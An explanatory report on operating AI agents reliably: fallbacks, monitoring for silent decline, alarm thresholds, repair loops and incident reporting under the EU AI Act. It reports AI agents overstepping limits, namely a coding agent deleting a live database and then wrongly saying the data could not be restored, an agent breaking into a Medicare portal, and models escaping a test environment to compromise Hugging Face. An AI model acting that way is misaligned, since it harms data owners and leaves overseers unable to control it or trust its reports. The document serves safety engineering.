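Lemkin reported that the agent then told him the data could not be restored. When he tried the restore anyway, it worked. The backup limited the harm, but it would have been useless if he had believed the agent. After a failure, people should check the backup system itself to find out what can be recovered, since an agent that has just made a serious mistake may also be wrong about how to repair it.

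A better design would have enforced the freeze by removing the agent's permission to write to the live database. It would also have kept the agent's working copy of the data separate from the live one, which Masad said Replit had started to do automatically. It would have kept the backups where the agent couldn't delete them, with a tested way to restore them without the agent.

### Matching the fallback to the situation

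Cruise's car moved without waiting for a person, while Waymo's cars waited too long for one. The two failures may be related, since Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. If a company responded to the blackout only by making its cars wait less, it could recreate the danger of the Cruise crash.

No single fallback would have been right in both cases. Bloomfield and Rushby propose giving a car several simple backups, each for a narrow set of conditions, and a detector that selects one. In heavy traffic, the backup might be radar with emergency braking. On a highway, another might use cameras to look further ahead and slow down earlier. Each would intervene less often and less abruptly than a single backup for all conditions.

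However, the detector can select the wrong response. Cruise's car could either make an emergency stop or pull over, and it selected the wrong one. Bloomfield and Rushby think recognising the conditions may be simple enough to do reliably, perhaps without AI. That is plausible for telling a highway from a city street, but the Cruise crash suggests it is much harder just after a collision, when sensors may be blocked and people may be in unusual places.

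When the detector's result is uncertain, the system should default to the fallback that does less harm if it is the wrong choice. After a possible collision with a person, the vehicle should stay still, because a blocked lane is a smaller harm than a second injury. If the shop can't tell whether the order service or the refund agent itself has failed, the agent should usually make no payments. A few hours' delay will annoy customers, but staff can still pay them the right amount afterwards.

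## Monitoring, responding and correcting after deployment

The refund agent's fallback takes over when order lookups start to fail, because failed lookups are easy to count. But suppose an update makes the agent subtract discounts twice. Every lookup still succeeds and every customer gets a prompt reply, so the shop discovers the error only if it checks the refund amounts.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation. In one example, a model scores credit applications for a firm that is gradually moving into a new group of customers. The model answers every application on time, but its scores suit the new customers less and less. UK financial regulators require firms to set a limit on how much disruption to an important service they could tolerate. If a firm defines that limit only in hours of downtime, the credit model never breaches it.

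Shelby argues that firms should also decide in advance what rate of wrong answers counts as a failure of the service, and switch to a fallback at that rate. The shop might switch when 2% of amounts are wrong. If it waited to decide until the rate had reached 3%, staff would have an incentive to call 3% tolerable, because switching would mean processing refunds by hand.

Shelby illustrates the proposal with three stylised cases and doesn't test it, but the argument needs little evidence. Measuring the correctness of a rented model whose provider can change it without notice is a harder problem, which Shelby acknowledges.

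### Noticing a decline

The shop can look for a decline in four places:

| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compare this week's mix of products, currencies and gift returns with last month's | A change in the agent itself |
| Fixed test cases | Rerun 1,000 old requests with known answers every night | New kinds of request |
| Audits | Staff decide a random sample of the day's requests again | Rare failures |
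| Overrides | Count how often staff change the agent's decision on held requests | Errors in requests the agent handled alone |

A change in the inputs is a warning sign, but it doesn't mean the system is failing. If gift returns rise sharply in January, the agent may handle them well, but the shop should audit more of them.

Fixed test cases help to locate the cause of a decline. If audit results get worse but results on the fixed cases don't, the requests have probably changed. If both get worse, the likely cause is the agent or one of its tools. The fixed cases become less useful if developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes them, so the shop should withhold some from the developers.

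Override counts are harder to interpret. If staff used to change 8% of held decisions and now change 2%, the agent may have improved, or staff may have stopped reading the decisions. The shop can tell which by adding known errors to the queue and seeing whether staff catch them.

Pan and colleagues also recommend tracking abstentions, tool errors and unusual sequences of actions. Each action can look ordinary even when the sequence doesn't fit the task, as when an agent looks up 50 customers' orders to settle one refund. They recommend extra logging for the mildest risks, pausing the agent or consulting a person for more serious ones, and isolating the system for the most severe.

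### Choosing an alarm threshold

Suppose the agent still calculates refund amounts itself and gets 1% of them wrong. With about 3,300 requests a day, the errors cost about $1,000 a day. An update then raises the rate to 3%, which costs an extra $2,000 a day.

Staff audit 200 random requests every day. They should find two wrong amounts on an average day before the update and six after it, but the number varies by chance. If the true error rate is p, the probability of finding at least c errors is

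P(X ≥ c) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k), summed over k from 0 to c − 1

For an alarm at six errors, this gives 1.6% on a normal day and 56% on a day after the update. The average wait for an alarm is 1 divided by the daily probability:

| Alarm at | False alarm about every | Average time to catch the rise to 3% | Extra loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errors | 19 days | 1.4 days | $2,800 |
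| 6 errors | 62 days | 1.8 days | $3,600 |
| 7 errors | 233 days | 2.5 days | $5,100 |

Six is a reasonable choice. The shop catches the bad update in about two days on average, and within five days 98% of the time, with a false alarm roughly every two months.

An alarm can be false, so the shop should check further before it switches to the fallback. It could audit another 500 requests the same day for $1,000, expecting about five errors if the error rate is still 1% and 15 if it is 3%. If the shop treats ten or more errors as confirmation, it will confirm about 3% of false alarms and miss about 7% of real declines.

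A monthly check would be much slower. If the update is equally likely to arrive on any day, the next check is 15 days away on average, and the shop loses an extra $30,000 by then. If the update arrives just after a check, the loss is $60,000. Checking monthly saves no money, because auditing 6,000 requests once a month costs as much as auditing 200 a day.

Auditing only 200 requests once a month would cost the shop less, but each check would miss the decline 44% of the time, raising the average delay to 39 days and the loss to about $78,000. At $2 per audit, daily checks cost $11,600 more a month than monthly ones and save about $74,000 per bad update, so they are worth the money only if the shop expects about two or more bad updates a year.

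A cheaper plan is to audit 200 requests a day for the five days after each update and fewer at other times. This costs $2,000 per update and still has a 98% chance of catching a rise to 3%. However, it only works if the shop knows when its provider changes the model, and it doesn't help when the customers change instead.

Small declines can cost more than large ones because they take longer to notice. If the error rate rises only to 1.5%, the shop loses an extra $500 a day. The alarm takes 12 days on average to detect this, so the extra loss reaches about $6,000. The shop can catch such declines sooner by also adding up errors over longer periods. In two weeks of audits, it should find 28 errors at the normal rate and 42 at the higher one.

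Audits of this size are too small to track rare failures reliably. At the agent's original rate of one disclosure in 10,000 requests, the daily sample would contain one about every 50 days, so the shop could take months to notice that disclosures had tripled. A program that searches every outgoing message for other customers' addresses would reveal the increase much sooner.

### The repair loop

Engineers call the process of learning from failures a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Pan and colleagues apply it to AI, where a repair might mean retraining a model, rewriting its instructions or narrowing its permissions. After the bad update, the shop would go through four steps:

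1. **Report.** Staff record each wrong refund, its severity, what the agent did, and which versions of the model, instructions and tools were in use.
2. **Analyse.** The daily audit and the follow-up contain 21 wrong amounts, and 14 of them involve discounted items. The new model subtracts the discount from a price that already includes it.
3. **Correct.** The shop returns to the old version at once. It then changes the order service to supply only the price that the customer paid, and tries the new model again.
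4. **Confirm.** Staff audit 600 new requests. If the rate were still 3%, they would expect 18 errors and would find ten or fewer only about 3% of the time.

If staff find ten errors or fewer, the shop can be fairly sure the repair helped. It can't be sure the rate is back to 1%, because a rate of 1.5% would produce only nine errors on average.

The last step is easy to skip, especially when the next day's audit looks good. But after a false alarm, the next audit will contain only two errors on average even if the shop does nothing, so a useless repair would look like a success. The shop should compare longer periods before and after the change.

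Every change to a model, prompt or tool needs new tests, because even a small change can alter seemingly unrelated decisions. A new model may interpret the same instructions differently. An instruction to be lenient about late parcels may also make the agent lenient about worn jackets. If the order service starts including tax in its prices, an agent that adds tax itself will overpay, even though nobody has changed the agent.

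A repair can cause a different kind of failure. If the shop fixed the discount problem by giving the agent access to payment records, the agent might get the amounts right but disclose more customers' data. The shop should therefore rerun its tests for every kind of failure in its reliability case, including the one it repaired. Pan and colleagues warn that a system that improves itself can lose earlier abilities or raise its score by exploiting the test.

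They also acknowledge that no one has yet measured how much their recommended controls for agents reduce failures in real use. Most studies of agents use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers made up. The repair loop has a long record in engineering, and it is reasonable to expect it to help with AI agents, but this has not yet been established.

### Disengagements per mile

To confirm that failures have become rarer, a company needs to know how much people used the system as well as how many times it failed. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with reports of self-driving car tests in California from December 2017 to November 2019. The data are old, and the cars had test drivers, so the results are not evidence about today's driverless taxis.

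A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode. For each company, Pan and colleagues modelled the expected number in month t as

miles driven × exp(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate per mile. The rate is multiplied by e^β each month, so a negative β means improvement. The ranges in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
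|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove far more miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements, but its rate was seven times as high.

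Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved, while Waymo and Zoox showed no clear trend. The simplest model assumes that the variance of the monthly counts equals their expected value, but Waymo's counts had about twice that variance and Pony AI's about three times. Waymo's rate seems to fall slightly under this model, but the fall could easily be chance once the analysis allows for the extra variance. Pan and colleagues conclude that the right response is to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress.

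Waymo's rate was already the lowest, so that doesn't mean it was doing badly. The improvement at Cruise and Pony AI may not have come from better software. Pan and colleagues mention changes in routes and in the mix of cars as possible reasons for the uneven counts, and moving tests to easier roads would also reduce a company's disengagements per mile.

Disengagements don't always coincide with crashes. A cautious driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and a car may hit something while still in autonomous mode. A company could reduce its disengagements by telling drivers to intervene later, which might cause more crashes. Pan and colleagues therefore advise against adding disengagements and crashes together unless the analysis accounts for their different severity.

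Collections of AI incidents usually lack an equivalent of mileage, such as the number of tasks completed. Suppose a public register lists ten data deletions by one coding agent and two by another. If the first agent has completed 10 million tasks and the second 100,000 (invented figures), the second deletes data 20 times as often per task, though someone reading only the register would conclude the opposite. Some incidents also never reach a register, and a well-known product probably attracts more reports. Such collections still show how agents fail, and the shop could use one to add rows to its failure table. To estimate rates, researchers would need records of failures together with task-hours or tool calls, as Pan and colleagues point out.

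### Slow detection and late notification

When a failure affects somebody else's system, the repair loop also has to include the people who run it. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from government emails and text messages:

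| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, and the prime minister said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But 83 days passed before OpenAI told the agency about a weakness that other attackers might have found too. The prime minister complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*,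 2026).

Detection took up to 54 of those days and notification took at least 29. A faster monitor would have shortened only the detection delay. The notification delay was procedural, because OpenAI already knew about the incident. The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency before it reached the portal, so an alarm on such attempts might have stopped it earlier.

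The shop can reduce such delays by setting separate time limits for detecting a failure, telling those affected and reading incoming reports. It can test the limit for reading reports by sending a harmless one to its own security inbox on a Friday evening.

### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident, within a legal time limit, to the authorities of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

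The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the provider doesn't yet have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report first.

Suppose an update makes a hiring tool discriminate against women from 1 March, and the provider finds out on 1 April. The provider must report the failure by 16 April. The month of discrimination before the provider found out doesn't count towards the time limit, so this rule gives providers little incentive to detect failures early. Article 72 of the Act partly makes up for this by requiring providers to monitor their systems after release. The European Union has told the Commission to publish guidance on the monitoring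 plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

After reporting a problem, the provider must investigate it without delay, assess the risk and correct it. The provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This can conflict with the wish to repair the system quickly, but a provider that has saved the faulty version and its logs can stop using that version without destroying the evidence.

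Article 73, which covers incident reporting, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and the amendments of July 2026 did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before then. In writing about the provisional agreement on the delay, the law firm Pinsent Masons also listed incident reporting among the duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting form that providers can use to prepare.

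The refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the shop would have no duty under Article 73 even if the agent deleted every order record. Incidents inside AI companies can also fall outside the article, since it covers systems that providers have placed on the EU market. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that it was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.
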